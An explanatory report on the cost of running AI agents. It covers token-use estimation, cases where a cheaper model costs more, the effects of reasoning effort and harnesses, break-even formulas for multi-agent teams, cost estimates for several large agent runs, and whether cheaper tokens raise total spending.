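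Customers would like to know the cost before work begins, and the study tested whether the models could predict it. Each model inspected the code with its normal tools, then estimated how many tokens it would need. The correlation between estimated and actual use was at most 0.39, so the estimates explained no more than about 15 percent of the variance. All the models underestimated their use, especially for input. For two of the older Claude models, producing the estimate cost more than twice as much as doing the task. Human judgment was not much better. About 7 percent of the problems that experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem they expected to take over an hour.

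If nobody can predict the cost of a single task, the practical alternative is to run a sample of tasks and use the average. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) shows that such a sample needs to be large, even without agents. Claude Fable 5 answered 30 problems from the 2026 AIME once each. It got them all right at a mean cost of 22 cents per problem, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the mean ran from 11 to 37 cents. The median was 10 cents, and the most expensive answer cost $1.99. A budget of 30 times the median would have covered less than half of the total bill, so an estimate should use the mean.

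A fixed testing budget usually gives more information if it covers more tasks instead of repeating the same ones. Moon ran Claude Sonnet 5 five times on each of the 30 problems, and the interval for its mean cost was still wide, from 4.4 to 10.1 cents. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from which problems are in the sample. Small cost differences also call for caution, because Sonnet 5 cost 15 percent more per answer when the request specified high effort than when it left the setting out, even though high effort is the documented default.

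Limits on the length of a run can also bias the count. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), a study of coding tasks with Kimi K3, at first stopped every run after 60 turns. It then reran the 112 runs that had hit this limit, allowing up to 120 turns, and 108 finished the task. With the 60-turn limit, the study would have recorded these runs as failures and undercounted the tokens they needed. The bias would also have been uneven, because the limit mostly stopped runs that began from a sparse description of the task.

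### When the model with cheaper tokens costs more

Models differ so much in how many tokens they use that the one with the lower list price often costs more to use. The first version of *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) compared eight models on nine benchmarks. The model with the lower list price cost more in 55 of 252 pairwise comparisons, or 22 percent. A revised version in May used twelve benchmarks, including some for agents, and the share rose to 32 percent.

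On one AIME problem from the study, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both gave the right answer, but GPT-5.2 wrote 1,023 tokens and Gemini wrote 12,335, nearly all of them hidden reasoning. GPT-5.2's answer cost 1.4 cents at $14 per million output tokens, while Gemini's cost 3.7 cents at $3 per million.

Running all nine benchmarks cost $643 with Gemini 3 Flash and $527 with GPT-5.2, although Gemini's list price was 78 percent lower. Gemini's higher total comes from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. On the other seven benchmarks together, Gemini cost $261 and GPT-5.2 cost $440. Which model is cheaper for a customer therefore depends on the kind of work.

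To find the cause of the reversals, Chen and colleagues recalculated every bill without charging for reasoning tokens, and the number of reversals fell by 70 percent. When they included agents in the revised version, they found that the number of turns was a second cause, since one model could take ten times as many turns as another on the same task.

In the paper's most dramatic comparison, Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5 on MMLU-Pro despite a lower list price, but Haiku ran with its reasoning mode switched off. The paper also analyzes cost separately from accuracy, as Moon points out. Some of the models that cost more than their price suggested may have given better answers, in which case comparing cost per correct answer would show fewer reversals, or different ones.

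### Effort, waste and the program around the model

The number of tokens per task can also change several-fold with the same model. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, raising Kimi K3's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest multiplied the cost of five coding tasks by 3.6 to 6.5. On four of the five, the model succeeded in at least 98 percent of all runs, so extra reasoning could barely raise the success rate.

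Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, tested the same model on a wider range of work, including customer service and general tool use:

| Change in effort | Change in output tokens | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| None to low | −1.48 million | slight improvement |
| Low to high | +0.99 million | from 69.7% to 78.4% |
| High to maximum | +0.80 million | no measurable change |

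Kimi K3 was not cheapest to run with reasoning switched off. On two of the four benchmarks, it wrote about twelve times as many tokens in visible replies and tool calls without reasoning as it did at low effort. Raising the effort from high to maximum mostly added cost, since only 12 percent of the additional tokens went to tasks that the model failed at high effort but solved at maximum.

The same study tried to measure how many tokens agents waste. A language model read the record of each run and marked text the agent could have left out without losing useful work, such as repeated plans, padding and explorations that led nowhere. It marked about 18 percent of output tokens. To check these judgments, the researchers deleted repetition and padding from Kimi K3's reasoning as it worked. On SWE-bench Verified, they removed 41 percent of the reasoning and the success rate stayed at about 89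 percent. On a benchmark of general tool use, they removed 46 percent and the success rate fell from 65 to 62 percent. Deleting all the reasoning lowered the success rate to 73 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 56 percent on the tool-use benchmark.

This suggests that future models could do the same work with much less reasoning, but customers cannot save that money today, because the judge could mark text for deletion only after the model had written it and the customer had paid for it. Shortening what an agent reads can even increase costs. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* describes an experiment in which removing 38 percent of the tokens in tool results raised the bill by 7 percent, because the agent took extra turns to recover what was missing.

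The agent program, often called a harness, also affects how many tokens a task takes. Zeng and colleagues found that Kimi K3 wrote more than four times as much reasoning in one harness as in another, on the same tasks and at the same effort setting. Three of the harnesses launched coding tasks in the wrong Python environment, which led to errors and retries. Anyone comparing an old model with a new one therefore needs to run both in the same harness, or the measured growth in tokens may come from the harness instead of the model.

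### Whether the growth will last

Token use per task has grown largely because AI companies train models to reason at length. They do this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to success. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that this training improves models mainly by enabling them to make good use of longer outputs. If he is right, the gains add to the cost of every run, whereas a company pays for training only once and can spread that expense over all its customers.

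Jean-Stanislas Denain goes through Ord's argument in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). Ord's evidence includes a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. On AIME problems, using a hundred times more computation to answer raised o1's score from about 20 to 80 percent. A hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33 to 66 percent, roughly half as much. At that rate, training computation would have to increase a hundredfold twice, or 10,000 times in total, to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in the computation used to answer.

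In December 2025 Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, asked what this does to the price of an agent's work. The essay builds on data from METR, a research group that measures the length of the tasks AI agents can complete. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of human work, at which it succeeds half the time. Ord defines an hourly cost from it:

> hourly cost = cost of a task at the model's time horizon ÷ length of the time horizon

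A METR chart shows how the time horizon of several models grows with spending. At the most economical point on each curve, the hourly cost ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Longer tasks cost more per hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 an hour at the limit of its ability. Models with longer time horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord calls this "moderate evidence" that hourly costs are rising exponentially.

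The evidence is weaker than that phrase suggests. The chart covers only a few models, and Ord did not plot hourly cost against release date, which a claim about change over time requires. As the essay acknowledges, METR seems to have estimated the costs of the newer OpenAI models from o1's prices, which may have made them look several times too expensive. The method also treats the spending limit for each task as the amount spent. Many tasks finish well below the limit, so the average cost of an hour's work is probably lower than these figures.

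Denain agrees that new abilities are often expensive per use when they first appear, but doubts that they stay expensive. The main example is FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini at high effort used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 percent. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort reached the same score with about 5 million. The number of tokens fell by a factor of 8.6 in eight months. The cost fell by a factor of about 3, a rate of fivefold per year, because GPT-5.2 has a higher price per token. The saving came entirely from using fewer tokens, and an index of token prices would have shown an increase.

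From this and other evidence, Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a fixed result falls 5- to 10-fold a year, the same range as the MIT estimate. The savings come from distillation, more concise reasoning, and better chips and software. Denain also thinks that reinforcement learning has become more efficient since o1, so the factor of 10,000 may be out of date. According to the essay, a model may need a minimum size to work well as an agent, and small models trained on the output of larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in practice.

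Ord and Denain can both be right, because they follow different tasks. Ord's argument is about tasks that have just become possible, and Denain's is about tasks that were possible before. Suppose that the cost of a newly possible task triples every year, while the cost of any given task falls fivefold:

| Task first possible in | Cost in year 0 | Cost in year 1 | Cost in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
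| Year 0 | $10 | $2 | $0.40 |
| Year 1 | – | $30 | $6 |
| Year 2 | – | – | $90 |

The cost of using the best agent triples each year, even though every task gets cheaper. The MIT group saw the same pattern in its benchmark data, where the cost of setting a new record rose while the cost of matching an old one fell. But a rising cost per task does not prove Ord's stronger claim about hourly costs, because the cost per hour of work would stay the same if the newly possible tasks also became three times as long each year.

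The table also shows that Ord's argument implies a delay before some new abilities are worth paying for. A customer willing to pay $10 for the task that first becomes possible in year 2 would have to wait for its cost to fall ninefold, which takes about 16 months if costs fall fivefold a year and about 11 months if they fall tenfold. If a forecast assumes that companies will use an ability as soon as a benchmark shows it, the forecast should add a similar delay whenever the first version costs more than the work is worth.

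The newest systems can use a very large number of tokens on one task. *AIM* (2026) describes a system of agents for automated research that used about 370 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens in one run on a single machine-learning task. At the prices of GPT-6.1 Sol, that run would cost about $750 with no caching and $47 if all the input were cached.

On more ordinary work, newer models can take more steps and still cost less. In the test with Treasury records, GPT-6.1 Sol made a median of 33 tool calls per attempt, and the older GPT-5.6 Terra made 16. The two models had the same list price for fresh input and similar prices for output, but an attempt with Sol cost about half as much, and a correct answer about a sixth as much. Tambi and colleagues attribute differences in cost on their benchmark mainly to the amount and price of uncached input. Sol also uploaded a file once and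 reused it in most of its reads, while Terra often sent the file again and ran into errors. One benchmark and one pair of models can't establish a trend, but they show why forecasters should not apply the growth in OpenRouter's average request to a task that agents already do. Forecasters should measure that task separately with each new model, and use a new starting cost for a task that agents could not do before.

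## How to work out whether a many-agent design is affordable

Two numbers give a first estimate of when a team of agents will become affordable: how many times more the team costs than a simpler design today, and how fast the price falls. Suppose the team costs *m* times as much and the price falls by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years the team costs *m*/*g*^*t* times what the simpler design costs now. Setting that ratio to 1 gives the break-even time:

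> break-even time in years = ln *m* / ln *g*

A team of agents that costs 15 times as much as the simpler design will cost what that design costs today after 3.9 years if inference prices halve each year, 1.7 years if they fall fivefold each year, and 1.2 years if they fall tenfold.

Because of the logarithm, the result is fairly insensitive to team size. If prices fall fivefold each year, doubling *m* adds only about five months. Errors in *g* matter more. For GPQA Diamond, the MIT group's 90 percent interval is a 2.4- to 11.5-fold fall each year, which gives a break-even time between 1.1 and 3.1 years for *m* = 15. For SWE-bench Verified, the central estimate gives 1.7 years, but the interval runs from about nine months to never because it includes the possibility that costs rise.

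The *m* in the formula is a ratio of costs, but people often use a ratio of tokens instead. To repair the failing test, the single agent used about 15 times as many tokens as the plain model but cost only 7 times as much, because most of the extra tokens were cached input. If prices fall fivefold each year, the token ratio gives a wait of 1.7 years instead of the correct 1.2.

### When token use grows as well

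The formula assumes that the team will use as many tokens in three years as it does now. If its token use grows by a factor of *h* each year, the cost falls only by *g*/*h*, and the break-even time becomes ln *m* / ln(*g*/*h*). For *m* = 15:

| Yearly growth in the team's tokens | Price halves each year | Price falls fivefold | Price falls tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 years | 1.7 years | 1.2 years |
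| 1.5-fold | 9.4 years | 2.2 years | 1.4 years |
| 2-fold | never | 3.0 years | 1.7 years |
| 3-fold | never | 5.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 5-fold | never | never | 3.9 years |

If the team's token use grows exactly as fast as the price per token falls, the team will always cost 15 times what the simpler design costs today. If token use grows faster than that, the team's cost rises every year.

If *g* is one of the MIT rates, *h* should cover only growth from adding agents or giving them longer jobs, but if *g* is a rate for the price per token, *h* has to cover all growth.

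Token use can grow faster than the number of agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* found that the number of turns (rounds of reasoning and response) grew as roughly the 1.7th power of the number of agents, so doubling a team multiplies the turns by about 3.3. If tokens grew the same way and prices fell fivefold each year, a company that doubled its team every year would need 6.5 years to break even, compared with 3.0 years if tokens grew in proportion to the number of agents.

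The curve comes from very small teams whose agents often consulted each other, so it is a poor guide to large ones. It also doesn't fit the software-building teams in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, which used the fewest tokens per agent at around eight members. The coding-tool company Cursor avoids most of the problem by keeping its agents apart. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Cursor engineer Wilson Lin describes a system in which planning agents hand out tasks, and the agents that carry them out never communicate with one another. Lin reports that the system's token output then grows linearly.

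### Affordable is not the same as worth buying

The break-even formula compares the team's future price with the simpler design's price today. By the break-even date, the simpler design will also have fallen in price, and the team will still cost 15 times as much.

Suppose a single agent costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 60 percent of the time, while a team costs $15 and succeeds 80 percent of the time. Each success costs $1.67 with the single agent and $18.75 with the team. If prices fall fivefold, those figures drop to $0.33 and $3.75, but a success with the team still costs about 11 times as much as one with the single agent.

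A lower price does change which tasks justify the extra money. The team is worth its additional cost when

> value of a success × (team's success rate − single agent's success rate) > team's cost − single agent's cost

In the example, the team costs $14 more and adds 20 percentage points to the success rate, so it pays for itself when a success is worth more than $70. After the price falls, the threshold is $14. If the team succeeded no more often than the single agent, no price would be low enough to justify it. The calculation also assumes that the customer has no cheaper way to get the additional 20 points, which is often wrong. For the price of one team run, the customer could run the single agent fifteen times, raise its reasoning effort or switch to a better model. A fair test therefore compares the team with a single agent given the same budget.

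### What extra agents add

The multiplier of 15 comes from a research system that Anthropic built in 2025. *The Harness Effect* (Sayed Ali, Novik and colleagues, 2026) cites the company's measurements, in which a single agent used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a multi-agent system used about 15 times as many. Because the 15 is relative to a chat, the multiplier for someone moving from a single agent to a team is 15/4, or a little under 4. If prices fall fivefold a year, using this lower multiplier shortens the break-even time from 1.7 years to ten months.

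Anthropic also found that the number of tokens used explained about 80 percent of the variance in performance on its research tasks. A team of agents may therefore do better largely because it uses more tokens, and a single agent with a larger token budget could achieve some of the same gain. Anthropic recommends teams only for valuable work that can be split into parallel parts.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, led by researchers at Google, tried to hold the budget fixed. It tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the "independent" design, agents worked separately and a final step joined their outputs without checking them. The "centralized" design had a coordinator, the "decentralized" one had agents debate each other, and the "hybrid" had a coordinator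 and also let agents message each other directly. All designs had the same tools and instructions. To even out the computation, the researchers gave the single agent more rounds of reasoning than each member of a team.

The average success rates were:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Team with a coordinator | Best team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | 63.1% | 63.1% |
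| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks (WorkBench) | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |
| Software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | 50.6% | 51.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | 34.6% |

Using a team lowered performance by 0.3 percent on average across all the benchmarks and team designs. That average includes a gain of 81 percent in finance and a loss of 70 percent in planning, where the independent design succeeded only 17 percent of the time.

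The difference comes from whether the work divides into independent parts. For a question about a merger, one agent can read the news while another reads the company's filings and a third looks at its operations. Making an object in Minecraft takes a few steps, each depending on the one before. In one example, a single agent finished in three turns, while the team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

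Teams also tended to add little where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. This was the most robust pattern in the study, and it held in 94 percent of cases on the two coding benchmarks. But a low single-agent score does not guarantee a gain. Single agents scored below 45 percent on three of the six benchmarks, and of those three, teams did much better only on finance.

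The budgets were less equal than the study's design suggests. The single agent and the team with a coordinator succeeded almost equally often overall (46.6 and 46.3 percent), so if they had used the same number of tokens, they would have had about the same number of successes per token. Instead, the single agent had 3.1 times as many. The researchers apparently matched the tokens used for reasoning but not all those used for messages and rereading, which a customer would also pay for. The single agent had 2.8 times as many successes per token as teams that debated, and 5 times as many as hybrid teams.

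Even the finance result looks less impressive once cost is included. If the coordinated team also used about 3.1 times as many tokens as the single agent there, and all tokens cost the same, each correct answer would cost 1.7 times as much, despite the team's 1.8-fold higher success rate. Each *additional* correct answer would cost as much as seven or eight runs of the single agent. That is a good bargain compared with paying an analyst for an afternoon, but a poor one if a better model would have found the answer alone.

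The Google-led study provides little evidence about long jobs, because its trials averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens, while a typical agent's conversation on OpenRouter runs to millions of tokens. One of the main problems that teams are supposed to solve is that a single agent loses track when its conversation gets too long, and this never happens on a short task. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin suspects that large teams work mainly because the planner's conversation never fills with details of the code and each worker reads only what its own piece requires, rather than because the agents work in parallel. The models in the Google-led study were also no newer than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its two coding benchmarks used only 20 tasks each, so any single result on them is uncertain by about 20 percentage points.

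### How orchestration changes the bill

The program that runs the agents can change the bill as much as the choice of model. Sayed Ali and colleagues work for Writer, which sells such a program to businesses. They ran 22 office tasks on six models, first with Writer's old agent program and then with its new one, at the same model prices.

| | Old program | New program |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per task | 14,200 | 8,800 |
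| Cost per task | $0.21 | $0.12 |
| Median time | 48 seconds | 27 seconds |
| Share of tasks completed | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The cost fell by 33 to 61 percent, depending on the model. Switching from the most expensive of the six models to the cheapest, while keeping the old program, would have saved 36 percent. The small rise in quality could easily be due to chance, since there were only 22 tasks.

In this study, a vendor tested its own product against a weak baseline. The old program sent a 49-kilobyte block of instructions on every turn and cut out the middle of a conversation when it grew too long. A team that already uses a well-built program should expect to save less. But the study priced all input at the full rate, so its figures leave out what the new program saves through caching. The new program puts text that stays the same at the start of each request and text that changes, such as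 the time or the current plan, at the end, so that more of its input is cached.

The most useful feature for a team of agents is a limit on how much they report to each other. When an agent in Writer's system delegates a search, the helper reads as much as it needs in its own conversation and returns a summary of at most 8 kilobytes. The lead agent includes only that summary in its later requests. This lowers *m*, the ratio of the team's cost to a single agent's, while savings that apply equally to both leave it unchanged. If prices fall fivefold a year, cutting the team's cost alone by 41 percent would bring its break-even date about four months closer.

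Bad orchestration has a much larger effect on big teams. Cursor had two versions of its system rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. Both versions used Grok 4.5. The old one saved 68,000 changes to the code in two hours, about 70 times the pace of the new one, but most of this activity was probably waste. Its agents produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts, which occur when several agents change the same code in incompatible ways, and Cursor stopped the run. The new version had fewer than a thousand conflicts in four hours and eventually passed every test. Someone who measured *m* with the old version would have concluded that large teams were far too expensive.

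### Many cheap copies or one expensive run

The same money can buy one attempt by an expensive model or many by a cheap one. He and colleagues describe this as a case of substitution between two inputs, in which a small model that uses many tokens can sometimes match a large model that uses few. Cursor publishes the scores and average costs of recent models on CursorBench, its own set of coding tasks. In November 2026 they included:

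| Model | Score | Cost per task | Runs for the price of one Fable 5.2 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 37.5% | $0.31 | 33 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 43.8% | $1.41 | 7 |
| Opus 5.5 | 50.0% | $2.85 | 3 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 63.7% | $6.54 | 1 |
| Fable 5.2 | 56.5% | $10.51 | 1 |

If the score *p* is the share of tasks solved and attempts succeed independently, *k* attempts solve a share of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Two attempts by Haiku would then solve 61 percent of the tasks for $0.62, more than Fable solves for $10.51. If Haiku always solves the same 37.5 percent and never the rest, even 33 attempts gain nothing. Actual results lie between these extremes. In the test with Treasury records, repeated attempts by Opus 5.5 fell well short of what independence would imply. Only a trial can show where a model falls in this range, so the customer should run the cheap model several times on a sample of real tasks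 and count how many it solves at least once.

Someone also has to pick out the right answer. Suppose checking one answer costs $1. One Fable run and its check then cost $11.51, which is enough for eight Haiku runs with a check for each. If a check costs $5, the price of one Fable run and its check covers only two checked Haiku runs. Running many cheap copies therefore suits work that a computer can check, such as formal proofs or code with a good set of tests. It suits a legal memo much less well, because a lawyer would have to read every version.

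In the table, Gemini 4 Neon scores higher than Fable and costs 38 percent less, so on these tasks a customer should try another single model before building a system that runs multiple copies of one.

Cheap models are also less reliable when they have to coordinate with other agents. In Writer's tests of delegation, in which an agent passes part of a task to helpers and combines their results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 85 percent of the tasks, Gemini Flash 3.5 completed 45 percent, and Qwen 3.6 completed 42 percent. Running independent copies avoids this weakness because no copy has to manage another.

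A mixed team can use an expensive model for planning and a cheaper one for the workers. Cursor tried several combinations in its SQLite experiment. Using GPT-5.5 in every role cost $10,565, including $9,373 for the workers. Using Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and Cursor's own cheaper model, Composer 2.5, as worker cost $1,339, including $411 for the workers. Both versions eventually passed the full set of tests, which the agents had never seen. Changing both models thus cut the bill by a factor of 7.9, about the same saving as waiting 15 months if prices fall fivefold a year.

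The whole run cost substantially more with Claude Fable 5, a better planner, than with Opus. The planning itself cost slightly less because Fable 5 planned more briefly, even though its price per token is roughly twice as high. But its workers used several times as many tokens as Opus's workers. Lin reports one run of each combination, so chance may explain some of the difference. Cursor also profits when customers choose Composer.

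The Google-led study supports the opposite choice about which role should get the better model. In its tests of web research, teams with a weak coordinator and strong workers did better than teams with a strong coordinator and weak workers. The difference in tasks may explain the disagreement. A worker with detailed instructions from Cursor's planner mostly has to follow them, whereas an agent searching the web has to recognize an important clue by itself. A customer with a new kind of task would have to try both arrangements.

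### Checking the arithmetic on three large runs

Large runs with published figures are still rare, and only one of the three best-known ones has a precise bill.

| Run | Agents | Duration | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler, Anthropic | 16 | two weeks | 2 billion input, 140 million output | just under $20,000 |
| Web browser, Cursor | hundreds, about 2,000 at the peak | about a week | "trillions", over an unspecified period | not disclosed |
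| Navier–Stokes, OpenAI | about 10,000 | 88 hours | about 130 billion output, input not disclosed | "millions of dollars" |

#### The C compiler

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can compile the Linux operating system's kernel, though it still relies on existing tools for some steps. The agents worked through nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost about $10 each on average.

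The published token counts do not fully account for the bill. Anthropic charged $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for Opus 4.6, which gives $10,000 for input and $3,500 for output. The remaining $6,500 or so may be for cached input that Carlini left out of the 2 billion input tokens. At $0.50 per million, that would cover 13 billion cached tokens and make the true total about seven times the published one. Because a published count can omit tokens in this way, the bill is better evidence of what a run costs.

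If all 16 agents worked around the clock, they put in about 5,400 agent-hours at $3.70 each. At first, each agent could take a different failing test. But compiling the Linux kernel was a single large task, so all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. During that period, the team cost 16 times as much as one agent but made about the same progress. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, handle most of the kernel's files, so each agent could look for faults in a different part of the rest.

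#### The web browser

Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that Cursor's agents wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser in close to a week. Most of Cursor's runs peaked at several hundred agents, but this one peaked at about 2,000, according to Willison (2026) in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*. More agents do not necessarily get much more done. In an early version of the system, 20 agents got through only as much work as two or three, because they had to lock a shared file before claiming a task and spent most of their time waiting.

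Cursor has not published the bill, but we can estimate it roughly from the company's other figures. The agents made 10 million tool calls in the week. If each call took one request of 86,200 tokens, the average for agents on OpenRouter in October, the total would be about 860 billion tokens. The agents ran on OpenAI's models, mainly GPT-5.2, which costs $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens. With output at 1 percent of tokens, nine tenths of the input cached, and cached input at a tenth of the normal price, the average price is $0.47 per million tokens, and the week would cost around $400,000. The real figure could easily be several times higher or lower, because requests were probably shorter in January than in October and nobody outside Cursor knows how much of the input was cached.

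The browser was also not a finished product; Lin writes that Cursor never intended it for outside use and expected its code to have flaws. Dividing the cost by a million lines of code would therefore be a poor way to estimate the price of working software. The same task can take very different amounts of code. In the later SQLite experiment, with Fable 5 as planner, the old system needed 64,305 lines to pass the tests and the new one needed 9,908.

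#### The Navier–Stokes search

In September 2026, OpenAI used a model more capable than GPT-6 Astra to settle the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Executives told reporters that the solution cost "millions of dollars" and involved roughly 10,000 agents, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents took 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, they used about 880,000 agent-hours, equivalent to one agent working for a century.

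OpenAI's announcement, which Willison quotes, gives about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages for this problem. The token count works out to 13 million per agent, or 41 tokens per second for 88 hours, a plausible speed for a large model writing almost without a break. The compiler agents, which spent much of their time running tests, averaged about 7 tokens per second.

OpenAI did not publish a price for the model or an exact bill. Willison calculates that the 300 billion output tokens used on all the problems OpenAI attempted would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million tokens. The same price gives $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes, which is consistent with "millions of dollars" and works out to about $7.40 per agent-hour. These figures exclude input tokens. If the agents read 14 tokens for every token they wrote, the ratio implied by the published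 counts for the compiler, input would have added $2 million to $19 million, depending on how much was cached. OpenAI's own cost was presumably lower than what it charges customers.

The $6.5 million also leaves out the attempts on other problems. OpenAI started the agents on every open Millennium Prize problem, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, and on several others. It could not know in advance which ones the agents would solve. Because the successes have to cover the cost of the failures, a laboratory planning a similar search should budget for closer to the full $15 million unless the other attempts also produced useful results.

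Nobody has published a run of the same search with fewer agents, so we can't tell how many were necessary. The number of agents mainly determines how long a search takes. If the work divides equally well among fewer agents, 1,000 working for 880 hours would use as many tokens and cost as much as 10,000 working for 88. OpenAI got its answer in four days instead of five weeks, but the break-even formula doesn't include the value of that speed.

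The formula can still estimate when a group with less money could afford such a search. A group with $65,000, a hundredth of the $6.5 million, would have to wait 2.9 years if the cost of the same result fell fivefold each year, or two years if it fell tenfold. Cheaper tokens on the same model are unlikely to be enough, since list prices for the top models have fallen slowly. Most of the fall would have to come from smaller models that reach the same ability, or from models that need far fewer tokens to find a proof.

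## How to test whether cheaper tokens raise total spending

The break-even formula holds the amount of work fixed. But people usually request more work when it gets cheaper, so a lower price can reduce the total bill, leave it unchanged or raise it. Those who expect a larger bill often cite the Jevons paradox.

### Coal, tokens and chips

The paradox comes from *The Coal Question* (1865), by the English economist William Stanley Jevons. He argued that a country burns more fuel when its engines become more efficient. *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024) quotes his response to the idea that it would burn less: "the very contrary is the truth". Efficient engines make work cheaper, which can increase demand for that work so much that total fuel consumption rises. The argument had a sudden revival in 2025, according to the Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* (2025).

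People often confuse the claim that cheaper tokens will increase use with the claim that they will increase total spending. Use of almost anything rises when it gets cheaper, but spending rises only if use grows by a larger factor than the price falls.

Jevons's own claim is closer to the second. Suppose a new engine does the same work with half the coal. Coal consumption rises only if people then want more than twice as much work. In AI, tokens correspond to the work, and chips and electricity to the coal. If better software lets a chip produce twice as many tokens and the provider halves its price, the number of chips in use and customers' total spending rise only if customers buy more than twice as many tokens. If the provider instead halves its price by accepting a lower profit margin, each token takes as much computing as before, so any increase in use requires more chips.

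### The threshold at an elasticity of one

The price elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage rise in quantity bought for each one percent fall in price. If ε is constant and *r* is the new price divided by the old one, then:

> tokens after ÷ tokens before = r^(−ε)
>
> spending after ÷ spending before = r^(1−ε)

The second line follows from the first because spending is price times quantity. After a price cut, *r* is below 1, so spending rises only if ε is above 1. For a tenfold price cut:

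| Elasticity | Tokens used | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | falls by 68% |
| 1 | 10 times as many | unchanged |
| 2 | 100 times as many | 10 times as high |

*Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) gives an example of an elasticity of one. A bank has approved $2 million for reviewing contracts with AI, and its supplier cuts token prices tenfold. The bank can now review ten times as many contracts for the same $2 million. The supplier can truthfully announce that its token volume has grown tenfold, though its revenue hasn't changed. If the bank had only three times as many contracts to review, its elasticity would be about 0.5 and the supplier would lose revenue.

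Rearranging the first line gives an estimate of ε from prices and quantities at two dates:

> ε = ln(tokens after ÷ tokens before) / ln(price before ÷ price after)

The calculation is easy, but the result is an elasticity only if nothing besides the price cut changed demand in the meantime.

### When developers redesign their systems

A fixed budget can't produce an elasticity above one, so a Jevons paradox needs another mechanism. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proposes one called the "structural Jevons paradox". In the paper's model, companies that build products on language models respond to lower prices by choosing designs that use more computing, such as agents that call a model many times per task. A price cut then raises tokens per task and possibly the number of tasks.

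By the cost identity, a price cut raises total spending only if token use grows by a larger factor than the price falls. In the earlier example of a tenfold price cut, a design with five times as many tokens halved the cost of a task. If the number of tasks stays the same, total spending also halves, which corresponds to an elasticity of 0.7. A design with twenty times as many tokens would double spending, for an elasticity of 1.3. Redesign alone therefore raises spending only if each task costs more than before, which customers would accept only for better results. Better results could also bring in more work, in which case spending could rise with a smaller increase in tokens per task. With five times as many tokens per task and three times as many tasks, spending would rise by half.

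Zhang and Zhang treat a language model as a form of capital. Their main assumptions are that data and computing make each other more productive, that returns to scale increase, and that a model's value depends on how capable it is compared with its rivals. From this theory they derive that falling prices lead to heavier designs and make total demand for computing "super-elastic". They then estimate the size of these effects with an "agent-based" simulation, in which the agents are simulated market participants, not AI agents. Because the simulation is built on the same theory, it can show how large the effects would be if the theory were right, but it can't show that real developers behave this way.

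In December, the two replaced this paper with a different one, *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026), written with a third author. It uses almost three years of weekly data from OpenRouter. Its new model still includes a term for how the number of tokens per unit of output responds to price. A structural Jevons paradox depends on this response, which is plausible, but Zhang, Zhang and Xu have not yet measured it. Their data did not allow them to estimate the term, so they set it to zero.

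### Comparing prices for the same model

Ideally, one would measure an elasticity by changing only the price. But list prices rarely change after a model is released, so customers mostly get a lower price by switching to another model, which also differs in quality.

Comparing models gives misleading results unless one adjusts for quality, because expensive models are usually better and their quality hides much of the effect of their price. Aubakirova and Midha (2025), in *State of AI*, examined more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic. According to BestHub's summary, *What 1,000 Trillion Tokens Reveal About the Rise of Open‑Source LLMs*, a 10 percent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use, an elasticity below 0.1. After adjusting for capability, speed and several other features, Zhang and colleagues estimate an elasticity of about 0.7 for a typical model.

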